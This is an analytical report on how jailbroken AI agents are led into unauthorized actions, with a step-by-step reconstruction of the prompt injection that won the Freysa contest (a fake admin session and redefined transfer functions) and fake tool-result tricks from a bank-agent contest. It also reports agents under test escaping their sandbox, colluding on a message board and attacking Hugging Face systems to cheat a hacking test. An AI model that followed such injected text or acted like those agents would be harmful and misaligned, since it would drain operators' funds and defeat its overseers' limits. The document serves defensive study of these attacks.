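# Documented cases of jailbroken AI agents taking unauthorized actions

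## What counts as a case

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act outside the conversation, for example by moving money, changing a file or messaging a stranger. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to act against restrictions set by its developer (the company that trained it) or its operator (the business that deployed it). Since 2023, people have used jailbreaks to get agents to send money, run code and enter other organisations' computer systems. Some cases happened in public, such as a 2024 game in which a player talked an agent named Freysa into handing over its prize pot. Others became known only when a company published an account of the misuse. Researchers have also shown that other agents could leak private data to an outsider who sent a suitably worded email.

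Headlines about rogue or jailbroken AI also cover incidents that don't count as cases here, such as chatbots reciting forbidden instructions, agents deleting a folder by mistake, and thieves logging in with a stolen password. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how an agent turns words into actions.

### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers and can use two tools, one to look up an order and one to issue a refund. To issue a refund, the model writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, that names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software reads the request, makes the payment and adds the result to the conversation.

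OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes tool use as a five-step loop. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, receives a call, executes it in its own code, sends back the output, and receives either a final answer or another call. The loop can repeat as many times as the task requires. Every unauthorized action by an agent therefore involves both a model that wrote a request and a program that carried it out.

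The text that the model reads before it writes the request is its context. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, write the context at step $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t),$$

where $p_t$ is what the user typed, $d_t$ is outside data such as web pages, $k$ is fixed knowledge, including the operator's instructions, and $h_t$ is the stored history of earlier interactions. At the shop these would be the customer's complaint, the carrier's tracking page, the refund policy and the notes from last month's chat.

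The notation separates the four parts with commas, but they all reach the model as text in a single context, and nothing in the model keeps them separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can pass in a value so that the engine never executes it as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Training and labelling can make it less likely to follow a stray instruction in a document, but he doubts that anyone will fix the problem the way programmers fixed it for databases. OpenAI also concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

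"Persuading" an agent is a loose term for supplying text that makes the model more likely to produce a forbidden tool call. The effect can be subtler than turning a refusal into compliance. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), injected text can change which tool the model selects, which values it fills in and how it interprets the results of earlier calls. For example, an agent might refund 400 euros instead of 40 while everything else in the conversation looks normal.

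### Where the restriction sits

Suppose the shop allows refunds only for lost parcels, up to 50 euros. Whether a prompt can get the agent to break that rule depends on where the shop has put it.

Some restraint comes from the model itself, which its developer trains to refuse certain requests. OpenAI separates hard rules from defaults, and lets operators and users override only the defaults. Training makes refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it, so text alone can sometimes get past it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk. The developer also doesn't know about the shop or its 50 euros.

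The obvious place for the limit is the operator's instructions, which the shop puts ahead of every conversation. OpenAI advises developers to state there when the model should and should not use each tool. A customer can overcome this limit with words alone too, probably more easily, because the rule and the customer's argument against it are both text in the same context. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents can be hijacked during simulated tasks. Marking off outside text, or repeating the user's request, cut the rate of successful attacks by at most 28 percent. A detector for injected text cut it by 86 percent, and a filter on the agent's tools cut it by 88 percent. The detector also lowered the agent's score on tasks with no attack from 69.0 to 41.5 percent.

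An approval setting makes the agent stop until a person agrees to the action. Text addressed to the model cannot give that approval, but it can shape what the person sees, and a clerk who has already approved two hundred refunds that day may not read the next one closely. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tells users to check confirmation requests carefully, which is sensible advice, but it shows that the control depends on the user. The risk is worse if the agent has a tool that can edit its own settings, because an attacker's text can then get the agent to turn approval off.

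The shop can also enforce the limit in code, so that the refund program rejects any amount above 50 euros, whatever a customer tells the agent. OpenAI goes further and recommends that developers not have the model supply any value the application already knows. If the shop's own code supplies the order number, a customer cannot talk the agent into refunding somebody else's order. David C wants designers to rely mainly on such limits and to assume, as the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call.

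Code stops only what its author thought to forbid, so a 50-euro refund for a parcel that arrived safely still goes through. Siu and colleagues likewise note that sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers confine agents, don't prevent misuse of the powers available inside them and may have flaws of their own. A program can also check the wrong party's permissions. In one of their examples, an employee who isn't allowed to open the salary database asks an agent that is, and the agent complies. Security engineers call this a confused deputy.

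A report that an agent "bypassed its safeguards" means little unless it identifies the safeguard. A clever message is enough to explain how an agent got past a sentence in the operator's instructions, but if the safeguard was a limit in code, the explanation must also cover how the program accepted the call.

### The names of the attacks

Researchers often use "jailbreak" narrowly. Siu and colleagues use it to mean a request for something the model should refuse in every setting, such as instructions for weaponising anthrax. They reserve "direct prompt injection" for a user's request that conflicts with the operator's instructions but might be proper elsewhere. For example, a model may have to withhold a company's pricing algorithm from a customer but could perhaps explain it to an internal auditor. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) instead distinguishes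 the terms by the attacker's aim, which is prohibited content in jailbreaking and control of the agent in prompt injection, and notes that people often conflate the two. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) observes that they overlap in practice, because an injection that hijacks an agent may also lead it to use its tools unsafely.

For judging cases the wide sense is handier. A jailbreak is any text that gets a model to act against its developer's or operator's restrictions, and prompt injection is the variety in which the model takes text it reads as an instruction. At the shop:

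- A customer keeps up a tale of hardship until the agent refunds 400 euros against the rules. This is a jailbreak, with no injection in it.
- A customer types a message that imitates a notice from management lifting the limit, and the agent pays. This is direct prompt injection.
- A dishonest buyer gets a hidden line onto the parcel-tracking page, and the agent follows it when it looks up the parcel. This is indirect prompt injection, because the text sits in third-party content.
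- Somebody plants a note in the agent's stored history that staff have approved unlimited refunds for one account, and the agent acts on it a week later. This is memory injection.

Patlan and colleagues write an attack as a disturbance $\delta$ added to one part of the agent's context: $p_t \oplus \delta$ for direct injection, $d_t \oplus \delta$ for indirect injection, and $h_t \oplus \delta$ for memory injection. An attacker can plant a false memory by tampering with the storage or through an earlier injection that leaves a trace the agent saves. The researchers tested storage tampering on two web-browsing agents, Browser-use and Agent-E. They first wrapped outside content in tags, told the agents to treat it as data, and added a warning about misuse of tools. Both agents then rejected most simple injections from web pages but remained vulnerable to false entries in their saved context.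 Agent-E, which plans its work before acting, followed a false step only when it looked like a natural part of the plan. Memory injection is hard to investigate because the conversation in which an agent sends money may contain nothing suspicious.

An attack can look like an ordinary request. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective real-world injections as increasingly similar to social engineering, which means manipulating people with plausible requests. A log without strange commands is therefore weak evidence that nobody manipulated the agent.

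### Three tests

An event counts as a case if someone used language to get an agent past a restriction, the agent acted without permission, and its action had an effect outside the conversation.

The customer's refund for a tale of hardship counts as a case, though small changes to the story would change that. The shop's instructions capped refunds at 50 euros, and his messages got the agent past the cap. The best proof would be a log in which the agent first refuses and later pays. He wanted the refund himself, so the permission the agent lacked was the shop's. The payment program sent 400 euros, which is a real effect even if the shop later recovers the money.

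| What happens at the shop | Language overcame a restriction | Agent acted without permission | Effect beyond the conversation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's story gets him 400 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Case |
| The story works, but the agent only promises the money | Yes | Yes | No | Not a case |
| The story works, but the refund program rejects the call | Yes | Yes | No | Failed attempt |
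| The agent misreads an order and refunds 400 euros | No | Yes | Yes | Error |
| A thief with the manager's password raises the cap and orders a refund | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary fraud |
| The manager raises the cap and orders a refund | No | No | Yes | Normal business |

The classification in the row about the promise is less certain than it looks, because a chatbot's words can bind a company. One ruling held Air Canada to its chatbot's mistaken advice.

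Whether an action was permitted takes the most care to judge. Siu and colleagues argue that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what task it served. When a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the agent is right to follow the website's instruction to "bake at 350°F," even though it didn't come from the user. They therefore count an outside instruction as an injection only if the resulting action fails to serve the user's task.

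That rule is a little too permissive. In another of their examples, the recipe page names a payment card, and the agent uses it to buy the ingredients. They call this a violation because only the user may choose the card. But buying ingredients serves the task, so the purchase would satisfy the source-authorization clause of their formal definition. Their verbal judgement is a better guide than that clause, because a user who asks an agent to shop for dinner hasn't agreed to let it use any card a web page suggests. Judging a real case therefore requires checking whether the user authorized the payee, the amount and the account, as well as the general errand.

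The person who jailbreaks an agent is sometimes its user, so it also matters whose permission is missing. A user who directs a coding agent to break into a company has authorized every step, but the agent's developer and the company that owns the systems have not.

The language test excludes several kinds of harm that can look like a jailbreak from outside. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant whose own planning drifts, so that it adds a skillet nobody requested to the basket because the recipe recommends a brand of pan. In another of their examples, the agent makes a proper request, but a tampered ordering tool sends the groceries to a thief's address and returns a false confirmation. The harm came from the tool, so no text had to overcome the agent's safeguards.

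The largest excluded incident took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 calls this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the hacking test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it lay outside their assigned tasks. Some agents pressed others to help with the wider effort to cheat the hacking test, but no outsider had persuaded them, so the incident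 fails the language test despite its seriousness.

This report counts proofs of concept as cases and labels them as such. In a proof of concept, researchers attack an agent in an account or test system that they control, so the action is real but the data are their own and there is no victim. A successful one shows that the attack worked against a particular product with particular settings. Separate evidence is needed to show that anyone has used the attack in the wild, meaning against real targets without their consent.

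## Collecting and grading the evidence

News of a jailbroken agent may come from a headline, a court filing, a screenshot or a company's blog, and each tends to leave something out. Recording every case under the same eight entries makes the gaps easy to see. The record below is for the customer who talked the shop's agent into a 400-euro refund.

| Fact | Entry for the refund | Why the record needs it |
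|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The customer, in his own messages | Users, operators and strangers have different rights over an agent |
| Restriction | Refunds for lost parcels only, up to 50 euros | Without a rule there is nothing to get past |
| Action | One call to the refund tool, for 400 euros | An agent may claim to have done something it never did |
| Permission exceeded | The shop's | The user may have approved every step while somebody else had not |
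| Effect | 400 euros left the shop's account | A forbidden call can fail, and a payment can come back |
| Evidence | The chat log and the payment record | Readers can check the other entries |
| Failed control | A sentence in the operator's instructions, with no check on amounts in the payment program | It identifies what a better design would change |
| Repair | A 50-euro limit in the payment program, with the date | It helps a reader judge whether the same attack would still work |

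One source rarely supports all of these facts, so the evidence entry should list a source for each. In the shop case, the payment record proves the loss, but only the chat log proves that the customer's story caused it.

An entry should say when a fact is unknown. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for a public archive of AI failures, tells editors not to name OpenAI or Google as a system's developer just because their products are common. It also points out that a product can change a great deal while keeping its brand name. The entry should therefore give dates and, if possible, version numbers for both the action and the repair.

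### What each kind of source can prove

A blockchain ledger is a public list of cryptocurrency payments that is very hard to alter. It proves that a sum moved from one wallet to another at a certain time, but usually doesn't record why. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* concerns AIXBT, a trading agent that reportedly lost 55.5 ether, about $106,200, in March 2025. The attacker is said to have broken into the agent's control panel and queued two prompts. If a stranger had instead persuaded the agent to send the money in a public chat, the ledger would show the same payment.

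A CVE entry, a numbered notice in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is good evidence that particular versions of a product had a flaw. Neither the entry nor a high severity score, which rates how bad an attack could be, shows by itself that anyone used the flaw against a victim.

Post-mortems and threat reports are easy to confuse. In a post-mortem, a company explains a failure of its own systems, while in a threat report, an AI developer describes how other people misused its models. Both can draw on logs that outsiders never see, which makes them valuable and hard to check. Atherton and McGregor note that such primary sources can be authoritative about what an institution did and still be written to protect it on the question of who was responsible. A company's admission of a loss it could have hidden therefore deserves more trust than its claim to have stopped the attack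 quickly. Threat reports are also limited because the developer can see the prompts and tool calls that passed through its service but may not know what happened on the victims' computers afterwards.

A researcher's proof of concept is better evidence if it is described in enough detail for others to repeat the attack than if it is only shown in a video, and confirmation from the vendor is better still. The harm, however, is often hypothetical. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on computer systems, describes a demonstration in which researchers from the security company Zenity planted false bank details by email and Microsoft's Copilot assistant repeated them. MITRE lists financial harm as the final step, but only "if the victim follows through with the wire transfer".

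A court or tribunal decision is good evidence of the facts the two sides disputed and of who must pay. It may contain little about how the agent came to act, because a judge who can decide liability without answering that question has no reason to address it. Legal documents vary in strength as evidence. Atherton and McGregor let editors state a formal finding as fact, but have them write "allegedly" for a pending lawsuit and keep that wording after a settlement in which nobody admits fault.

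Press accounts built on deleted posts are the weakest of these sources. They show that a claim was circulating, and perhaps that a reporter saw the original. Atherton and McGregor accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it, but they advise against screenshots that can't be traced to their origin. An archived copy made before the deletion would be much better. Articles can also differ on details. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, on a transfer by the trading bot Bankrbot in May 2026, links to two reports, one giving the sum as $200,000 and the other as $150,000.

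Several accounts can also come from one source. ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of hacking methods, has an entry on the 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. MITRE breaks the campaign into 26 rows, one for each technique. Every row cites the same reference, so the rows usefully organise that account but don't corroborate it.

### Four steps from laboratory to confirmed harm

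Once the record is complete, a four-step scale shows how far the evidence takes the case.

| Step | Meaning | Evidence needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shown in a laboratory | The attack works on a test agent or a simulated task | A method and results that others can check |
| 2. Shown against a live product | The attack works on a released product, with the consent of whoever owns the account and data | A run on the released version, with date and settings, or confirmation from the vendor |
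| 3. Attempted in the wild | Somebody aims the attack at a target who has not agreed to it | Traces from the target or the service, such as a malicious email in a real inbox |
| 4. Carried out in the wild with a confirmed effect | The agent acts, and the action changes something for the target | Proof of the effect that doesn't depend on the attacker's or the agent's word, and proof that the text caused the action |

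Moving from step 1 to step 2 requires checking what the researchers attacked. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes MITRE's cases, describes an attack on a customer-service agent in *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*. Zenity had built the agent itself in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making agents, and modelled it on one that the consultancy McKinsey used. The attack therefore reaches step 2 for an agent built with Copilot Studio, but it is not evidence that anyone broke into McKinsey's agent.

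Even a polished demonstration does not move a case from step 2 to step 3. An urgent software update does not either, because vendors also fix flaws that nobody has exploited.

Step 4 is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence of both the unauthorized action and the jailbreak that caused it. A ledger may prove a theft while its cause remains a guess, and sometimes a chat log shows the agent complying but nobody can find the payment. Such cases should stay below step 4 until evidence for the missing part turns up. The scale doesn't measure importance. A laboratory attack that would work on millions of inboxes may matter more than a confirmed theft of 50 dollars.

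MITRE uses a similar scale in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three labels for the evidence behind a technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. "Demonstrated" is looser than step 2, because a realistic system may not be a product on sale. "Realized" covers both attempts and successes.

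The larger difference is that MITRE's labels apply to techniques, while the four steps apply to individual cases, so a case that uses a "Realized" technique may still be only a demonstration. Closely related techniques can also have different labels. For example, MITRE rates acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets, as "Realized", but acquiring datasets in particular only as "Demonstrated".

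### How the databases collect and label entries

Researchers and officials can search several public collections, but these collections count different things. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no consensus on the definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025.

Human editors run the AI Incident Database. They modeled it partly on the CVE catalogue and had collected over 750 incidents from more than 3,000 reports by September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). An editor attaches news articles, court papers or company statements to a numbered incident and writes a short summary. The editors record public allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on whether they are true. The title of the AIXBT entry therefore contains both "alleged" and "purported",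 as the entry rests on a single press report. The same page carries risk labels assigned by a machine. Such labels also need checking, since the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* reports that a language-model tool for sorting incidents still gets some of them wrong.

The editors' rules also keep some attacks off the incident list. Atherton and McGregor normally treat a proof of concept as an "issue", meaning a hazard that hasn't yet caused harm, so most cases at steps 1 and 2 don't become incidents. A failed attack counts as near harm only if a real target was in credible danger and something outside the system prevented the damage. If the agent's built-in safeguard worked as designed, the event usually doesn't qualify. Researchers therefore can't use the list to work out how often attacks fail. Atherton and McGregor also expect famous companies, spectacular events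 and English-language news to be overrepresented, and warn against treating the number of incidents as a safety rate.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates almost the whole process. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those that involve AI.
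2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm from three articles, chosen by the ranking of their outlets.
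5. The software compares the new summary with older ones and merges events that look the same.

The OECD states that it doesn't independently verify the information in its monitor. The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event and is likely to file later ones as a separate event, so a correction published a week later could appear as a second incident and leave the first summary unchanged. The monitor's totals should also be treated with caution, because the methodology page gives a figure of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

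MITRE's catalogues are written for people who defend computer systems. MITRE's *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024) describes ATLAS as covering both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams, so a case's inclusion doesn't mean there was a victim. ATLAS held 33 case studies by September 2025. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) announced a filter that lets readers sort ATLAS techniques by maturity.

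MITRE also runs a more private incident exchange. Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative* reports that anyone can submit an incident online. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) explains that MITRE anonymises the data before sharing it, and only with a group of trusted contributors. Anonymity probably encourages companies to report embarrassing failures, but it also prevents outsiders from tracing a case back to its evidence.

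### Checking a label: the Freysa contest

The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* is a good entry to practise on. According to its machine-written summary, a participant's message got the Freysa agent to release a prize of about $47,000. The explanation below the summary classes this as a "realized incident" with harm to property, on the grounds that the agent's behaviour caused financial loss. The entry is also labelled with reputational harm and lists "Business" as the affected party.

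The agent did transfer the money, against its instructions. But the summary mentions an "adversarial game" and a "prize pool". The organisers had invited players to talk the agent into paying, so the payout was the prize for winning, and nobody lost money they hadn't agreed to put at risk.

The OECD's definition may have contributed to the mistake. It covers cases where an AI system led to harm to property but doesn't mention whether the owner had consented to the risk, so a model can easily classify "manipulated to transfer funds" as theft. Taking the majority label across several articles corrects for one odd article, but it doesn't help if the classifier makes the same mistake on all of them.

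Two entries in Freysa's case record explain its grade. Under "permission exceeded", the agent's instructions forbade the payment, but its operators had agreed to the attempt. Under "effect", a real sum went to a player who had won it. Freysa therefore belongs at step 2, as an attack shown against a live product, even though the payment was real. It should not be counted as a theft, but it is useful for studying how words alone can get an agent to pay.

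## Reconstructing an attack: Freysa and the prize-money agents

Outsiders can rarely check how an agent came to make a payment, because the company that runs it keeps the instructions and conversation private. The Freysa contest of November 2024 is an exception because its organisers published the agent's instructions and source code, the players' messages went into a shared chat, and the fees and prize moved over a public blockchain. Anyone can therefore reconstruct the attack and check whether the reported sums follow from the published rules.

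### The rules of the contest

Freysa opened on 22 November 2024. It was a language model that controlled a wallet of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Players paid to send it messages, and whoever got it to release the money would win the whole pool. According to CoinDesk, its creators remain unidentified.

Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the published code, reproduces the agent's instructions. Under them, the agent must decide whether to send the user money and assume that a financial team will act on its decision. They also contain the order "Under no circumstances agree to give people money." The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) quotes a slightly different wording of this order. The passage in Starlog doesn't mention a game, so nothing in it gave the model a reason to doubt that its operator meant the order.

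The agent could call two functions: approveTransfer, which released the pool to the message's sender, and rejectTransfer, which turned the request down. Starlog describes no human approval or filter between the model's decision and the payout, so a single call to approveTransfer was enough.

The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 percent more, up to a cap of $4,500. Players paid in ether on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. Seventy percent of every fee went into the pool. Accounts differ on where the other 30 percent went. In The Block's later article *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the reporter assumed that it went to the developer. According to an emailed answer in Freysa's name, which the developers passed on, 15 percent of the fees went back to players and 15 percent funded later rounds. CoinDesk reports that part of the fees bought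 players FAI, a token associated with the game, which may be the players' 15 percent.

SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, another summary of the code, adds that the pool started at $3,000. If 1,500 messages failed, a timer would start, and the game would end once an hour passed without a new attempt. The last person to write would then get 10 percent of the pool, and the other players would share the rest according to how many messages they had sent.

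### The winning message

Most of the failed attempts that reporters describe gave Freysa reasons to pay. Some players posed as security auditors who had found a vulnerability. One wrote that approving the transfer would "validate humanity's experiment". These players acknowledged that a rule prohibited the payout and asked the agent to break it. The winner, p0pular.eth, instead sent a message that made paying out look like following the rule.

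In *0xfreysa/agent*, the software developer Simon Willison published a log he had extracted from the site's source code and believed to be the winning conversation. The Block's description of the trick matches the log. The message had three parts.

The message began by imitating the end of one session and the start of another, this time in an administrator's terminal. Freysa's real instructions were in the same context as the players' messages, along with at least ten earlier attempts. A false session break encourages the model to treat all of that as finished, and the mention of an administrator makes what follows look like instructions from the operator. The opening also told the agent to output only a tool call, with no apology or explanation. This made a refusal less likely, because a model that has started to explain itself can easily end up refusing.

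The next part redefined approveTransfer as the function for money coming into the treasury and rejectTransfer as the function for money going out. It also repeated the order to protect the funds. If the model accepted the new definitions, it could call approveTransfer without any apparent conflict with that order.

Finally, the player offered to contribute $100. Asking for the prize would have failed even if the model had accepted everything so far, because the new definitions called for rejectTransfer when someone tried to withdraw money. Only an offer of money led to approveTransfer. The message had changed the model's description of that function but not the code behind it, so when the agent called it, the program sent the pool to the player.

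The attack was a direct prompt injection. This explanation shows how its parts fit together, but it doesn't prove that each was necessary. Someone could test that by sending the message to the same model many times with one part removed. But SourcePulse notes that the project doesn't specify the exact model or its configuration, so even in this unusually open case, a rerun might behave differently for reasons unrelated to the wording.

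### What a check in code would have changed

If the payment program had refused to pay anyone outside a list of approved recipients, the call would have failed whatever the model believed about approveTransfer, because the winner's wallet would not have been on the list. A program could also have checked whether the promised $100 had arrived. Better still, the operator could have given the agent no role in incoming payments, because a blockchain wallet can receive money without anyone approving it.

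A check that blocked every player would have made the game impossible to win. The organisers needed the gap, so its presence doesn't show that they were careless. The game still shows what an ordinary business would risk by connecting a model to its treasury in the same way.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) took 4,371 messages from a later contest, in which people tried to manipulate a payment agent at a simulated bank, and replayed them against 14 models in two set-ups. In the first, the software carried out every transfer the model requested. In the second, a program first checked the transfer against a fixed policy on recipients and amounts. Three of the contest's five levels allowed payments only to certain recipients. On those levels, 140 replays without the check sent money to a forbidden recipient. With the check, none did, and 25,370 replays still included a successful payment to an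 approved recipient.

Most of the 140 came from a trick much like p0pular.eth's. Attackers had typed a fake tool result saying that the bank's verification tool had already cleared the payee. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations, this fake result accounted for 111 forbidden transfers and worked on seven of the 14 models. Like the Freysa message, it gave the model false information about its tools rather than asking it to ignore a rule. The check looked up the actual recipient, who was still not on the list, without reading the conversation.

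Uchibeke founded the company that develops this check, so he has an interest in the result, but he has released the data and the scoring code. A more important limitation is that the check had no way to determine whether the person asking was entitled to the payment. All 25,370 payments it approved followed messages from people trying to manipulate the agent, and they passed because the money was going to a permitted address. A list of permitted recipients would have kept a stranger from taking Freysa's pool, but it would not have stopped a false invoice in the name of an approved supplier.

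*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a smaller test in which two Claude models operated a cryptocurrency wallet on a private test network. Six of the ten tasks contained planted instructions. The models mostly ignored or declined them, or a safety filter blocked the calls, but both models proposed a deposit into a fake version of a bridge, a service that moves funds between blockchains. A transaction guard and a list of permitted addresses, both enforced in code, each refused the deposit. When the researchers scripted the same attack and had a language model judge the transaction instead, both variants of the judge allowed it. This is only one attack, but it gives reason to doubt that a second model can replace a fixed rule, since a convincing story can mislead both models.

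### Checking the sums

According to published reports, 195 players sent 482 messages and the prize was 13.19 ether. The Block values it at $47,316.05, while Willison gives about $45,000. The last fee is $444.36 in Willison's account and $449.22 in The Block's later article. Olatunji rounds it to $450 in *Freysa AI Surrenders $47,000 Prize after Clever User Exploits Language Loophole*. The fee rule lets readers check these figures against each other.

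If the first message costs 10 dollars and each one after it costs 0.78 percent more, the fee for message number *n* is

$$f_n = 10 \times 1.0078^{\,n-1}.$$

The pool after 482 messages is the starting sum plus 70 percent of all the fees:

$$P_{482} = 3000 + 0.7\sum_{n=1}^{482} f_n = 3000 + 7 \times \frac{1.0078^{482}-1}{0.0078}.$$

| | From the published rules | As reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for message 482 | $419.82 | $444.36 or $449.22 |
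| All fees together | $52,961 | – |
| Prize | $40,073 | $47,316.05 |

The last fee calculated from the rules is therefore about 6 percent below Willison's figure, and the calculated prize is about 15 percent below The Block's. Both are close enough to support the general account. A claimed prize of $200,000 from the same number of messages would have been far too high to fit the rules.

Rounding in the 0.78 percent rate doesn't explain the differences, since even 0.785 percent gives a last fee of only about $430. Perhaps the program calculated fees in ether, starting from an amount worth $10 on the first day. If ether then gained about 6 percent against the dollar during the week, the last fee would match the reported one. The same gain would raise the predicted prize to about $42,400, which is still almost $5,000 short. Alternatively, the reports may have missed a few messages, since the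 rule gives a fee of about $443 for message 489. That correction also leaves the predicted prize about $5,000 too low.

So the simple rule probably leaves out some of the money that entered the pool. The organisers may have started with more than $3,000 or added some later, or more than 70 percent of the fees may have gone into the prize. If the pool started at $3,000 and grew only from fees, and the price of ether did not change, about 84 percent of the fees would have had to go into the prize to reach the reported sum. The payments on Base show each deposit separately, so checking them could settle the matter before anyone relies on the 70 percent figure.

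Under the formula, the fee doubled about every 89 messages, and the last 86 messages brought in half of all the fees. By the end, a message cost $444.36, but the prize was 106 times as large, so a player who saw even a 1 percent chance of success could still expect to gain by sending another. The contest ended before the fee reached its $4,500 cap, which would have happened at message 788.

### Later rounds and other contests

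The Block's later article also covers the next two rounds.

| Round | What the player had to achieve | Share of fees added to the prize | Highest fee | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act I | Get Freysa to release the funds | 70% | $4,500 | $47,316.05 |
| Act II | Much the same as in Act I | 70% | $20 | $12,920.08 |
| Act III | Get Freysa to say "I love you" in a conversation of five messages | 80% | $200 | $20,843.04 |

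The organisers lowered the cap in Act II because the cost of Act I had put people off. If fees alone built the prize, players must have sent at least 923 messages. The Block reports that somebody won it in a similar way to Act I, so the organisers had not fixed the weakness after the first public defeat. That makes sense for a game that needs a winner, but a second loss of the same kind would be much harder for a business to excuse.

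Act III had different rules. The organisers hid the agent's instructions at first and revealed them over seven days. The published condition for winning was to get Freysa to declare its love, and according to The Block's description of the rules, no instruction forbade Freysa from doing so. The agent paid out when a player met that condition, so Act III is not a case of an agent acting without permission, even though the player used language to obtain real money from it.

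After that, Freysa's organisers moved further from the original idea and ran games whose prizes were not rewards for breaking a rule. In two of the next games, Meme Engine and Encyclopedia Galactica, players submitted written contributions. The prize pools were roughly $5,500 and $4,400 when The Block wrote about them. In Act IV, players competed through digital "Twins" of themselves. Christopher's *Freysa AI Act IV* puts the entry price at 0.1 ether, later reduced to 0.09.

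Several other projects copied the first Freysa game and let outsiders supply the agent. In Nethermind's *Teeception*, a "defender" writes an agent's instructions and backs them with ether, and an "attacker" who gets past them collects the money. The defender earns part of the fees from failed attempts. An early project page described the game as "not yet functional". HackQuest's *InjectMe*, an entry in a 2026 programming competition, has similar rules, except that the defender's instructions are secret and the defender keeps everything if nobody wins. ETHGlobal's *ETHGuardian*, a prize-winning competition entry, offers agents at several levels of difficulty, each with a wallet that players try to empty.

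These rules give the defender a reason to want the agent to resist, which Freysa's organisers did not obviously have. That would make a successful attack more impressive. But secret instructions also make the attack harder to reconstruct, and a dishonest defender could collect fees for an agent that has no way to pay out. To address this, InjectMe runs each judgement in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which program it ran. This can show that the agent ran as advertised, but outsiders still need the instructions and messages to work out why an attack succeeded. Each of these games needs a traceable payout, and a message that caused it, before it counts as a documented case.

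Contests in which a sponsor pays the winner belong in a separate group. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a competition with $10,000 in prizes, in which teams wrote emails to manipulate an email agent. Each combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level. Uchibeke counts 839 participants and 208,095 attempts. The agent didn't control the prize money, so a prize is evidence that the judges accepted an attack, but not of what the agent could do.

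The same applies to Uchibeke's bank, where the company offered $500 for beating level 3, $1,000 for level 4 and $5,000 for level 5. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) reports 588 wins in 788 attempts on level 1 and none in 879 on level 5. This contrast, which he presents as evidence for his check, is weak evidence because the level 1 policy let the agent pay anyone, while the level 5 policy allowed no payments at all. A working check would produce roughly that result even if every player were equally persuasive. His later replay is much more informative because it sent the same messages to the same models with and without the check.

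### Was the payment unauthorized?

The payout was a prize, not a theft, but one could object to counting Freysa as a case of unauthorized action at all. The organisers connected a payment function, approveTransfer, to the agent, published its instructions and charged people to try to trigger a payout. An operator who really wanted to prevent payments would have removed the function.

The organisers invited players to try to make the agent pay, but they told the agent, in effect, that paying would be a failure, and it paid. The invitation therefore doesn't settle whether the agent's restrictions held. If a company had used the same model, instructions and functions to guard its real treasury, the model would have received the same message in the same context. The company's sincere wish to protect its money would have made no difference, because nothing in the text would have conveyed it.

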